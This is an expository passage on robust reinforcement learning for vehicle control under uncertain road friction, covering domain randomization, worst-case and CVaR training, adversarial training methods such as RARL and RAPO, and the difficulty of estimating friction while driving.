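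Designers must also choose whether μ changes within an episode. Peng and colleagues kept friction constant throughout each episode. A driving policy trained this way never goes from asphalt onto ice during training. Redrawing μ at every step is no better, because the variation averages out. If a simulator draws μ uniformly between 0.3 and 0.8 every tenth of a second, a stop from 27 m/s takes about five seconds, or 50 draws. The average μ over a stop is then about 0.55, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 between stops. Every stop is almost the same length, and the policy learns to rely on a μ of 0.55. A more realistic simulator would vary μ with position, for instance with a correlation that fades with distance, as in Ojala's friction maps.

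Usually an engineer sets all this by judgement. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey that leaves out autonomous driving, conclude that ranges remain largely empirical. They also describe three ways to automate the choice:

- Some methods widen the ranges as the policy improves. This finds the range a policy can master, which may differ from the range on real roads.
- Others adjust the distribution until simulated motion matches recordings of the real machine. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses a version that does this before training, with a fixed set of recordings.
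- Language models can also propose the ranges. In one system He and Xu cite, these matched human designs, but they regard it as an open question whether this extends to safety-critical choices.

Because recordings of low friction are scarce, a distribution fitted to everyday driving would probably put too little weight on slippery roads.

### One speed for every road

A policy without memory chooses its action from the current observation alone, and during gentle driving that observation is the same at μ = 0.8 as at μ = 0.3. The policy must therefore approach an obstacle at the same speed on both roads, although the best speeds in the 50-metre example are 28.0 m/s at μ = 0.8 and 17.2 m/s at μ = 0.3.

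The compromise can be very cautious. Suppose μ is uniform between 0.3 and 0.8, and the reward is the approach speed if the car stops in time and nothing if it crashes. A policy that drives at the highest safe speed for some friction value m stops whenever μ is at least m. Its average reward is then proportional to

√m · (0.8 − m)

This expression falls as m rises from 0.3 to 0.8, so the best choice is m = 0.3. The policy approaches every road at 17.2 m/s, as if it were the most slippery one, even though the only penalty for a crash is the lost reward. On the road with the most grip, it drives 39% slower than it safely could.

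According to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), wide randomization makes learning harder and less stable and tends to produce overly conservative policies. A policy with memory can compromise less between friction values if it can infer μ from recent motion. However, in *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023), a policy without memory did best on the real robot.

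### How an average can hide rare ice

The same method produces a reckless policy with a different distribution. Let μ be 0.8 (dry road) with probability 0.9 and 0.3 (ice) with probability 0.1. The obstacle is again 50 metres away and the reward for a safe approach is the speed in m/s, but a crash now gives a reward of −C. Only two speeds are worth considering: the highest that is safe on ice and the highest that is safe on the dry road, 28.0 m/s. Any speed between them crashes on ice and earns less than 28.0 on the dry road.

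The slow choice earns 17.2 on both roads. The fast choice earns 28.0 on the dry road and loses C on ice, so its average is

0.9 × 28.0 − 0.1 × C

This is higher than 17.2 if C is below about 80. If ice occurs in only 1% of episodes, the fast choice has the higher average for any C up to about 1,060. At C = 500, for instance, it averages 22.7, clearly more than the slow choice, even though it crashes on every icy road.

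Rare ice also makes training noisier. Peng and colleagues updated their policy with batches of 128 episodes. If 1% of episodes are icy, 28% of batches contain no ice, and updates from those batches can only push the policy toward driving faster.

An engineer can raise C or include more ice in training than real roads have. In this example, if more than 39% of episodes are icy, the slow choice has the higher average reward even when C is zero. The distribution p(μ) therefore sets how much risk the policy takes, and a distribution that matches the real frequency of ice may be a poor choice for training. Engineers can also optimise for the worst cases instead of the average.

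Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove a general result that covers the rare-ice problem. Define a policy's loss on a road as the gap between its return and that of the best policy for that road. Suppose some policy loses at most K on every road. The policy with the highest average return has the lowest average loss, so its average loss is also at most K. Losses are never negative, so on a type of road with probability q it can lose at most

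K / q

In the example, the slow choice never loses more than 10.9, the difference between the two speeds. With 10% ice, the bound on the loss on ice is therefore 109. The fast choice comes close to this bound, losing 98 on ice at the highest C for which it still has the better average. With 1% ice, the bound is ten times higher.

Chen, Hu and colleagues also prove more encouraging results for policies with memory. In one result, the total loss grows only with the square root of the length of the drive, so the loss per step shrinks. This requires that the real road is among the simulated ones and that the vehicle can reach any state from any other within a bounded expected time. A crash violates the second condition, since a wrecked car can't return to the road. They also construct a case without that condition in which the total loss grows in proportion to the length of the drive.

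### Friction randomization on a small racing car

*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025) shows the trade-off between speed and safety on a 1/8-scale car. The researchers recorded 36 minutes of human driving and fitted a single-track model with a detailed tyre formula to the data. They used this model as a simulator to train racing policies for an L-shaped track 17 metres long and one metre wide. The reward was progress along the track in metres, with a penalty of 1 for leaving it.

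Czechmanowski and colleagues multiplied the friction at the start of each episode by a random factor from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. They compared σ = 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1. They also trained a second set of policies with all the parameters of the car model randomized this way, including mass, inertia and weight distribution. Each policy then drove 20 laps. To measure safety, they added up the car's distance beyond the track edge over time, so being two centimetres outside for a tenth of a second counts as 0.002 metre-seconds.

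As σ for friction increased, lap times tended to rise and the off-track error fell. Randomizing all the parameters had a similar effect, but these policies were slower overall and left the track by more than those trained with random friction alone. Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute the slower laps to the policies' lack of memory, which forces them to drive in a way that works for every version of the car. The off-track error may also have been larger because, although driving slowly protects a car against low friction, no single way of steering suits both a front-heavy and a rear-heavy car.

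Training took place in simulation. The paper does not state outright whether the 20-lap tests of randomization used the physical car, though its stated aim was to find the strategy that transfers best to the real world.

For the later, physical experiments, Czechmanowski and colleagues chose the policy with σ = 0.02 for friction only. Its laps averaged 5.77 seconds, compared with 5.80 for an MPC using the same car model and 5.94 for a human driver who had placed fifth in a Polish championship for radio-controlled cars. The policy's average lead over MPC is smaller than the variation between laps, but its fastest clean lap was also 0.08 seconds quicker than MPC's. MPC stayed on the track better, with less than half the policy's off-track error.

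With σ = 0.02, friction is within 4% of the fitted value in about 95% of episodes. This range allows for the effects of dust and temperature on a track whose grip the engineers have already measured, but it does not prepare the policy for ice. Even at σ = 0.1, a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 would be more than six standard deviations from the mean, so it would practically never occur in training.

Even with randomized parameters, the simulator still had to model the car accurately. When Czechmanowski and colleagues left the steering and drive delays out of the simulator, their policy took 18% longer per lap on the real track. Randomizing friction can't reproduce these delays because they are a structural feature of the car.

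Randomizing camera images can lead to the same trade-off. In *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Miniature Autonomous Car Racing*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2020) found that policies trained with altered images completed more laps in simulated races but drove more slowly. They avoided the slowdown by training a fast policy without randomization, then training a second network to copy its actions from altered images. This works because the right steering command stays the same when a reflection appears on the track. The right command changes with friction, so the actions of a policy trained on a dry road would be the wrong ones to copy on ice.

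### A test below the training range

Randomization helps most if the policy can also handle roads somewhat outside the range it trained on. Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this in *TC-Driver*, using simulated small racing cars. During training, they drew μ from a normal distribution with mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.0375. For the test, they lowered the mean by 0.2, more than five standard deviations, and kept the same spread.

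The experiment compared three controllers. The end-to-end policy received only the car's motion and its position relative to the track. The trajectory-following policy, TC-Driver, also received 30 points of a planned path and lost reward for straying from it. The third, a model predictive controller (MPC), kept the original friction value. Each controller drove 21 laps of the training track, with a new friction coefficient μ for each lap.

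| Controller | Laps with a crash | Average time of completed laps |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end policy | 95% (20 of 21) | 59.0 s |
| TC-Driver | 14% (3 of 21) | 53.5 s |
| MPC with the original μ | 38% (8 of 21) | 46.3 s |

Ghignone and colleagues do not claim that TC-Driver is better than MPC. They expected the MPC to struggle because the test friction was outside the range its model could handle, and they suggest that an MPC could learn its parameters during the drive. In a test by Zhou, Chang and colleagues, an adaptive MPC lowered its estimate of μ in time to avoid a crash, which supports that suggestion. With the correct friction value, Ghignone and colleagues' MPC completed every lap on three other tracks, while TC-Driver crashed in 13% of laps.

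The numbers are also small. If TC-Driver and MPC were equally likely to crash, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 16% of such comparisons.

TC-Driver's slower pace may explain much of its advantage. Lowering μ from 1.05 to 0.85 reduces the highest cornering speed by 10%, and TC-Driver's average speed was 14% below that of the MPC. But slow driving alone does not prevent crashes, since the end-to-end policy was the slowest and crashed most. That policy also had problems unrelated to friction, swerving on straights and crashing in 38% of laps on the three other tracks.

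Both of the learned policies were trained on random friction values, and the published comparison includes no version of TC-Driver trained at a single value. The planned path clearly helped, but the experiment does not show how much randomizing friction contributed.

### Drifting on a proving ground

In *Sim-to-Real Application of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous, Real Vehicle Drifting*, Tóth, Viharos and colleagues (2024) transferred a learned policy to a full-size car, a 302 kW production sports car with rear-wheel drive. The policy had to hold a steady drift, in which the car circles with its rear tyres saturated and its nose pointing into the turn. A separate controller brought the car to 28 km/h, and then the policy took over the accelerator and steering. The target was a forward speed of 10 m/s with the car pointing about 19 degrees away from its direction of travel.

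Tóth and colleagues tested policies on the real car and added randomization in response to the results, until one could drift both in simulation and on the proving ground. This implies that earlier versions fell short on the real car, but they report neither how many failed nor which change solved the problem. The final simulator varied several things:

- the friction coefficient, between 0.6 and 0.95
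- noise in the measured speeds and turning rate
- delays of 0.5 to 20 milliseconds in the signals to and from the policy
- the engine torque produced by a given pedal position

In the published test run, the real car began to drift 2.2 seconds after the policy took over and was still drifting when the recording ended at ten seconds. The drift built up more slowly than in simulation, and the car drove a smaller circle. Tóth and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to their simulator, which reproduced the engine's response poorly.

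The run shows that a policy trained only in simulation can control a real car beyond the grip limit. It is weaker evidence that such a policy can handle unknown friction, because the car drove on dry asphalt with a fitted friction coefficient of about 1, slightly above the training range. The policy handled lower values only in simulation, and Tóth and colleagues leave values below 0.6 to future work.

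Friction is also unusually easy to sense while drifting. The target drift requires a sideways acceleration of 8.8 m/s², which is 94% of the maximum at μ = 0.95. The policy receives the car's speeds, its turning rate, and how fast these are changing, which together give the car's acceleration. It can therefore respond to the available grip even without memory, which would be impossible during a gentle approach to an obstacle.

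### Which kinds of randomization matter

To find out which parts of a randomization scheme are useful, researchers can remove them one at a time. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, did this for a 1/10-scale car with a separate motor for each wheel. They drew three tyre parameters afresh for each episode, including the height of the force curve, which plays the role of μ and ranged from 0.3 to 0.4. They also added a disturbance d to the tyre forces that changed during the episode:

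dₜ₊₁ = 0.95·dₜ + 0.1·εₜ

where εₜ is random noise. Each disturbance loses half its strength in about 14 steps, so it resembles a short slippery or grippy patch more than noise that averages out at once. The car's starting state and the path it had to follow were random too.

In simulation, each policy attempted a figure-eight 100 times. The test was deliberately harder than training, with stronger disturbances and a force-curve height between 0.2 and 0.5.

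| Randomization removed from training | Success rate | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.15 m |
| Tyre parameters | 73% | 0.16 m |
| Starting state | 46% | 0.23 m |
| Changing disturbance | 80% | 0.16 m |
| Path | 73% | 0.22 m |

The starting state made by far the largest difference to the success rate. A policy that always starts in a good position gets little practice at recovering from a bad one, whatever the friction. Removing the tyre randomization lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points and removing the disturbance raised it by 5, but either difference could easily be due to chance in 100 attempts.

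On the real car, only the policy trained with every kind of randomization worked. The policy with the highest success rate in simulation, 80%, was among those that failed. The successful policy's average path error on the figure-eight was 0.22 metres, compared with 0.14 in the matching simulation. On a track with varying curvature, its error was 0.23 metres, three times the simulated value. Zhou, Lu and colleagues conclude that the changing disturbance is essential for handling forces that their simulator leaves out, although they give no trial counts for the policies that failed.

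## Training for the worst case

Domain randomization optimises average performance, so it can favour a policy that crashes on every icy road if ice is rare. Worst-case training instead optimises performance at the friction value where the policy does worst. Engineers have to decide which values of μ are possible, but not how often each one occurs.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The friction values or dynamics models that an engineer considers possible form an uncertainty set, U. In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities P can be any member of U, and the aim is to find the policy that achieves

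max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ]

Taking the minimum is like letting an adversary see the finished policy and then pick the road. In the 50-metre example with μ between 0.3 and 0.8, a policy that drives faster than 17.2 m/s crashes if the adversary picks μ = 0.3. The best robust policy therefore approaches at 17.2 m/s.

Ordinary Markov decision processes have a standard solution method, dynamic programming. It rests on the Bellman equation, which sets the value V(s) of a state equal to the best action's reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The robust version adds a minimum:

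V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · min over p in U(s,a) of E_p V(s′) ]

Here U(s,a) contains the possible probability distributions p of the next state s′. A computer can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the only solution. Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* established this in 2005. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) builds a training method on this result.

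The result requires rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. In effect, the adversary can change the friction at every step.

### What rectangularity does to a fixed friction value

A car on a uniform road with an unknown μ does not fit the rectangularity assumption, because the same μ applies in every state. An example adapted from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows the difference. Suppose a car has to choose between two roads every day, and the same one is always icy. A policy with memory finds the good road by the second day at the latest, and a policy that picks at random gets it half the time. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, the adversary can put ice on whichever road the car picks each day, so no policy ever gets the good road.

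Rectangularity also makes friction measurements useless. Suppose the car in the 50-metre example first brakes hard for a moment and slows at 7.8 m/s². If μ is constant, it must be 0.8, and the car can safely approach at 28.0 m/s. With a rectangular set, μ may fall to 0.3 at the next step, so the car still can't safely exceed 17.2 m/s. Kim and Sreenath state that, in general, a policy that uses only the current state does as well under rectangularity as any policy with memory.

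According to *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), rectangular uncertainty sets can be very conservative when the transitions in many states depend on common factors. Friction is such a factor. The assumption that uncertainty is independent across states does the least harm where friction changes every few metres, because a measurement there soon stops being useful anyway.

Researchers keep the rectangularity assumption because the mathematics is much harder without it. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the error is then no longer guaranteed to shrink with each repeated pass, and the general problem is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a similar trade-off: a non-rectangular set is narrower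 and less conservative but has a weaker performance guarantee. Grand-Clément and Si (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that existing non-rectangular models don't avoid this difficulty, because wherever dynamic programming works for them, an equivalent rectangular set exists.

The friction coefficient μ is a single number, so an engineer can test a finished policy from μ = 0.1 to 1.0 in small steps and take the worst result. Practical training methods similarly use samples instead of solving the robust Bellman equation exactly.

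### Training on the worst tenth of cases

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the average result over a chosen worst fraction ε of cases. With ε = 100% it is the ordinary average, and as ε approaches zero it approaches the worst case.

In the two-speed ice example, 10% of roads are icy, so the worst 10% of cases for the fast choice are the icy ones. Its CVaR at 10% is therefore −C, where C is the crash penalty. The slow choice earns 17.2 on every road, so its CVaR is 17.2, which is higher than the fast choice's even if C is zero. But choosing the slow speed means the car drives 39% slower than it safely could on the 90% of roads that are dry.

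This result depends on ice being at least as common as the chosen fraction. If only 1% of roads are icy, the worst 10% of cases for the fast choice consist of one part ice and nine parts dry road, and its CVaR is

0.1 × (−C) + 0.9 × 28.0

That is the ordinary average for 10% ice, so the fast choice is again better if C is below about 80. CVaR at 10% in effect multiplies the frequency of rare disasters by ten. An engineer who uses it still has to know roughly how common ice is, although an error in that estimate matters less than with the average.

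Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, turned CVaR into a training method for neural network policies. The engineer supplies a probability distribution over the simulator's parameters and a fraction ε. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of parameters.
2. Run the policy for one episode with each set.
3. Keep the fraction ε of episodes with the lowest returns, which is 24 episodes at ε = 10%.
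4. Update the policy on those episodes alone.

Training on the worst episodes from the start was unstable, because the policy had too few good episodes to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues used all the episodes for the first 100 rounds, then switched to the worst ones.

The experiments with EPOpt used two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner. The hopper experiments varied mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, with friction between 1.5 and 2.5. The table gives the hopper's returns over a grid of test parameters.

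| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Random parameters, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Random parameters, worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Random parameters, worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Training on the worst 10% more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 5%. Training on the worst 5% gave lower figures in all three columns, perhaps because each update then used only 12 episodes. The hopper lost far less average performance in becoming robust than the car in the ice example did, probably because one way of hopping works almost equally well for the whole range of parameters. For the car, no single approach speed is close to the best on both ice and dry asphalt.

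### Learning an adversary

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains the adversary as a second policy. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats a modelling error as an extra force. The adversary pushes on fixed points of a simulated robot, such as its feet, and its reward is the negative of the main policy's reward. Training alternates between updating the main policy and updating the adversary, keeping the other fixed each time.

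The engineer chooses where the adversary can apply force and how large the force can be. Raising the force limit is similar to lowering ε in EPOpt, the fraction of worst cases used for training. If the force is too large, the main policy always fails and learns nothing. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated tasks. In four tasks, the adversarially trained policies earned a higher average return than standard ones even with no disturbance. In the fifth, an easy task, the two were similar. Pinto and colleagues also report that adversarially trained policies performed better when mass and friction changed.

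Applying a force to a simulated car is an awkward way to imitate a change in road friction. If the simulator assumes μ = 0.8 and the road has 0.3, a 1,500 kg car in full braking has about 7,400 newtons less braking force than the simulator predicts. To reproduce this, the adversary has to push the car forward with a force equal to half its weight, but only during hard braking. An adversary limited to a tenth of the car's weight can imitate a drop in μ of no more than 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.7. Pinto and colleagues note that an adversary in a simulator could also change the friction coefficient directly.

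Keeping the two policies in balance is difficult. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that the adversary can learn faster than the main policy, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. To prevent this, the paper measures the damage relative to the size of the disturbance, so that the adversary gains little from just making the disturbance larger.

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports the same problem with a simulated car that had to keep or change lanes. The adversary could alter the steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum, and it tended to apply the full 20% constantly. Some driving policies became too cautious, some never recovered from early failures, and others learned to handle only that one disturbance.

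Ma and colleagues then gave the adversary a bonus whenever it stayed below the limit. They also trained each side against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. In tests with slower steering or a different distance between the axles, most of the adversarially trained policies were less safe than an ordinary policy and earned less driving reward. Only the policy trained with both changes was safer than the ordinary one, and it earned slightly less reward. The tests show that adversarial training can make a driving policy less safe when the model is wrong, though they did not vary friction.

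### Two tests with changed friction

Treede's master's thesis from the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters*, compared EPOpt and RARL on a robot arm that has to roll a ball to the centre of a plate and hold it there. The abstract mentions a successful transfer to the real world, but the thesis reports measurements only from simulation. Treede chose the standard friction values arbitrarily because the real ball and plate were not available to measure.

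The most influential parameters were the height of the ball's centre of mass and its rolling friction. When rolling friction was lower than the standard value, EPOpt still brought the ball to rest near the centre, but RARL failed. When it was higher, EPOpt tilted the plate too cautiously and the ball stopped short. RARL got the ball within 10 centimetres of the centre in that case, while an ordinary policy missed by more than twice as much.

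Treede's explanation is that RARL's adversary pushed the ball away from the centre, which resembles extra friction, so the policy learned to push harder. That is the wrong response when the ball rolls too easily. The type of disturbance used in training determined which friction errors the policy could handle. For a car, an adversary that only holds the vehicle back would prepare the policy for deep snow or a headwind, but not for a loss of braking force on ice.

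The thesis also casts doubt on the value of CVaR. The version of EPOpt that trained on the worst 10% of episodes did worse than the one that used every episode, and its CVaR failed to improve during training. Treede suspected that the random starting positions were the cause, since the worst episodes may be those with the hardest starts. But CVaR still fell when every episode began from the same position. The strength of RARL's adversary also needed careful tuning. A limit of 0.01 newtons, about 0.3% of the ball's weight, worked best, and with a limit of 1 newton the policy learned nothing useful.

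*Autonomous Vehicle Drifting Under Dynamically Changing Road Friction Using Adversarial Agents* (2025) applies adversarial training to tyre friction. In simulation, a rear-wheel-drive car has to start and hold a circular drift at 10 m/s. The driving policy acts every hundredth of a second, and the adversary sets the friction coefficient μ to any value between 0.35 and 1.05 every tenth of a second. Changing μ more often than that had no effect on the first driving policy.

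That first policy trained on the same range of μ, but μ stayed constant within each episode. The researchers then trained ten adversaries in turn, each against a driving policy that had trained against the previous adversary. The last of these driving policies was less consistent across the ten adversaries than the first policy, because it had specialised in its most recent adversary. A final policy that trained against all ten could handle them all.

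The clearest result comes from a test in which μ drops from 0.75 to 0.35 just as the drift begins. The first policy spins out, while the final policy starts the drift and holds it. Both had trained on values as low as 0.35, so the range alone can't explain the difference. However, the first policy had never trained with friction that changed during an episode.

The drop is a weak test of generalisation, though, because the first adversary had found it and the final policy had trained against that adversary. The study also includes no policy trained on friction that changes at random within each episode, so it does not show whether the adversary was necessary or whether any sufficiently slow variation would have worked.

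### Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization

Kim and Sreenath's method, Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization (RAPO), starts from a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. In place of EPOpt's sharp cut-off between good and bad episodes, it gives each simulator k a weight

w_k ∝ ρ_k · e^(−βh_k)

where ρ_k is the simulator's original weight and h_k is the average value of the states it leads to under the current policy. Simulators in which the policy does badly therefore appear more often in training. The number β determines how strongly. The method sets β so that the new weights differ from the original ones by a fixed budget κ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

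In the ice example, a budget of κ = 0 leaves the weight of ice at 10%, and the fast choice is better for any C below about 80. A budget of 0.1 can raise the weight to 26%, which lowers that limit to about 14. A budget of 0.29 can raise the weight to 39%, and then the slow choice is better even if C is zero.

RAPO also makes the value of each next state more pessimistic. It draws several possible next states, looks up their values V, and replaces the ordinary average with

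−(1/η) · ln(average of e^(−ηV)) − ε/η

Here ε is a second KL budget. As η grows, the first term moves from the average of V toward its minimum. The best η depends on the situation, and finding it exactly at every step would take too long, so a small neural network learns to predict it. Each round of training updates this network, the driving policy, its value estimates and the simulator weights.

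This second part is rectangular, since every state and action has its own KL budget, and that suits friction badly. If a car brakes fully for a tenth of a second and random effects spread the resulting speed by 0.05 m/s, the adversary needs a budget of about 48 to turn a road with μ = 0.8 into one with μ = 0.3. With the same spread and budget for gentle braking, the adversary can make a car braking at 2 m/s² speed up. The simulator weights don't have this problem, because every simulator in the collection follows the laws of friction.

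Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated walking robot, scaling its friction, mass, inertia and motor strength between 0.5 and 1.5 times the standard values. RAPO had the most stable returns of the five methods, although raising friction above the standard value made no difference. They then used a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable. For the test in unfamiliar conditions, they doubled the largest load weight and cable length used in training and made random disturbances up to twice as strong.

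| Training method | Tracking error, familiar conditions | Tracking error, unfamiliar conditions | Crashes, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

EPOpt's caution made it less accurate in familiar conditions and did not make it crash less often than plain domain randomization. RAPO lost almost no accuracy in familiar conditions, but it needs more computation per step. The crash rates are uncertain. Kim and Sreenath say they come from 20 episodes, which cannot produce a rate of 12% or 16%. Even no crashes in 20 episodes would be consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 14%. Neither task involves a wheeled vehicle.

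### Optimism in exploration, pessimism in safety

All these methods assume a simulator that can represent the real road. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) considers a policy that has to learn the dynamics from the real system, and uses a car's brakes as its motivating example. At 17.2 m/s, a purely pessimistic learner can stop the car within 50 metres by braking at 2.9 m/s², whether μ is 0.3 or 0.8. If it never brakes harder, it gets no evidence that the road has more grip, so it never learns that it can drive faster.

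Their algorithm, RH-UCRL, learns a dynamics model that gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty for every state and action. Before each episode it makes two choices:

- The driving policy is the one with the best worst-case return if the unknown part of the dynamics turns out as favourably as the data allow.
- The adversary is the one that does most damage to this policy if the unknown part turns out as unfavourably as the data allow.

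Both then act on the real system, and the new data reduce the uncertainty. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates to choose which policies to try, but at the end it returns the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate.

Curi and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of friction adversary. One can vary friction in response to the car's state, which represents a road with icy patches. The other acts without observing the state, which represents a fixed but unknown μ and avoids the excessive caution that rectangularity causes on a uniform road.

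In tests on simulated robots, RH-UCRL generally had the best worst-case returns after 200 episodes, while RARL did poorly even after 1,000. On one task, balancing a pole, only RH-UCRL withstood a newly trained adversary. The tests that changed the simulation's parameters varied mass but not friction.

The algorithm is proven to find a nearly optimal robust policy after enough episodes, but the proven bound on how many it needs is impractically large. The bound contains a factor C^(2H), where H is the number of steps in an episode and C is at least 2 for a car whose speed carries over from one step to the next. For a five-second stop with ten decisions a second, that factor is at least about 10³⁰.

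The optimistic episodes are a more immediate problem for a car, because RH-UCRL runs them on the real system with an adversary that might, for example, change the road surface. This is feasible on a test track with a large run-off area. Some optimism is safe even on a road. At 17.2 m/s, the car can try full braking 50 metres before the obstacle and stop in time on either surface. It is not safe to approach at 28 m/s to find out whether the road is dry, but RH-UCRL has no rule for distinguishing between the two experiments.

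### Excessive caution and values outside the set

Critics of worst-case training usually object that it makes vehicles too slow to be useful. A car that always prepares for μ = 0.1 would approach the obstacle 50 metres away at 9.9 m/s, or 36 km/h, even on a dry summer road. Defenders usually reply that the engineer can narrow the uncertainty set, for instance by using a separate set for summer or data collected during the drive.

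Narrowing the set makes the car faster only by removing protection against the cases it leaves out. The table shows this for the 50-metre example when the true μ is 0.3.

| Lowest μ in the set | Approach speed | Speed at the obstacle if μ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17.2 m/s | 0 |
| 0.4 | 19.8 m/s | 9.9 m/s (36 km/h) |
| 0.5 | 22.1 m/s | 14.0 m/s (50 km/h) |
| 0.8 | 28.0 m/s | 22.1 m/s (80 km/h) |

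Raising the lower friction limit from 0.3 to 0.4 makes the approach 15% faster, but if the limit is wrong, the car hits the obstacle at 36 km/h. A worst-case policy, like one trained at a single friction value, leaves no margin for friction below the lowest value it trained on.

A policy can sometimes handle conditions outside the set it was trained on. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper with a fixed body mass and found that it coped with a broad range of other masses, though the range was wider when they also varied mass in training. In braking, however, even the most cautious policy in the table, which drives at 17.2 m/s, would hit the obstacle at 50 km/h on ice with μ = 0.1. The drifting study's lower friction limit of 0.35 would exclude much of the ice, and some of the packed snow, that Hjort and colleagues measured in northern Sweden.

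## How much a vehicle can learn about grip before it needs it

A cautious policy drives slowly because it has to allow for the lowest friction it might meet. If the vehicle could measure μ in time, it could rule out the low values and speed up. But a tyre's response depends strongly on μ only when the tyre is close to its limit, so the vehicle usually has to use much of its available grip to measure it.

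### Why gentle driving reveals so little

The table gives the sideways force on a tyre on two roads, one with μ = 0.8 and one with μ = 0.3, using the formula from Zhou, Chang and colleagues. The tyre carries 4,000 newtons and has a cornering stiffness C of 50,000 newtons per radian. The fourth column converts the difference between the two forces into the sideways acceleration of a car on four such tyres.

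| Slip angle | Force at μ = 0.8 | Force at μ = 0.3 | Difference in acceleration | Share of grip in use at μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2° | 171 N | 166 N | 0.01 m/s² | 14% |
| 0.5° | 417 N | 386 N | 0.08 m/s² | 32% |
| 1° | 796 N | 678 N | 0.29 m/s² | 57% |
| 2° | 1,448 N | 1,036 N | 1.01 m/s² | 86% |
| 4° | 2,378 N | 1,200 N | 2.89 m/s² | 100% |

The accelerometer in Ojala's simulated car has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², so a single reading can't distinguish the two roads until the slip angle reaches about 1°. At that angle, the tyre on the slippery road is using more than half its grip.

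Averaging many readings helps, but slowly. For small slip angles the gap between the two forces is roughly

(C·tan α)²/3 × (1/F₁ − 1/F₂)

where F₁ and F₂ are the largest forces available on the slippery and the dry road. The gap grows with the square of the cornering force. Since the noise in an average of n readings falls only as 1/√n, a car that corners half as hard needs sixteen times as many readings.

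Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the car knows its slip angle exactly. At a slip angle of 1°, an error of 0.16° changes the force as much as switching from one road to the other. Ojala's simulated steering sensor alone has noise of 1.7°.

Ordinary driving gives a lower bound on μ. If a car brakes at 3 m/s² without locking its wheels, μ is at least 0.31 at that spot. Safe driving requires a lower bound, but this one can't exceed the grip the car has already used.

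### The slope of force against slip

The table uses the same stiffness C for every road. If stiffness were lower on slippery roads, a car could infer μ from the slope of the force curve near zero slip, while the force is still well below its peak. In a review of this "slip-slope" approach, Ojala reports that the slope varies with the road surface, but that estimates of it are noisy and it doesn't always correspond to the available friction.

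The Burckhardt curves illustrate the second problem. Their slope at zero slip is c₁c₂ − c₃, which is 30.2 for dry asphalt and 28.6 for wet asphalt. The slopes differ by only 5%, although peak grip is about a third lower in the wet. Snow should be easier to recognise, with a slope of 18.3.

But these slips are tiny. Braking at 1 m/s² requires a slip of about 0.35% on the dry curve and 0.8% on the snow curve. If the car's speed signal has noise of 0.1 m/s, as in Ojala's simulation of satellite positioning, a single slip reading at 20 m/s is uncertain by 0.5 percentage points. On that snow, braking at 1 m/s² already uses more than half the available grip.

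### Filters that estimate μ while driving

A Kalman filter predicts the vehicle's next state from a dynamics model and then corrects the prediction with new measurements. The correction is large if the prediction is uncertain and small if the measurements are noisy. To estimate the friction coefficient μ, engineers treat it as one more unknown and add a tyre model that links it to the tyre forces.

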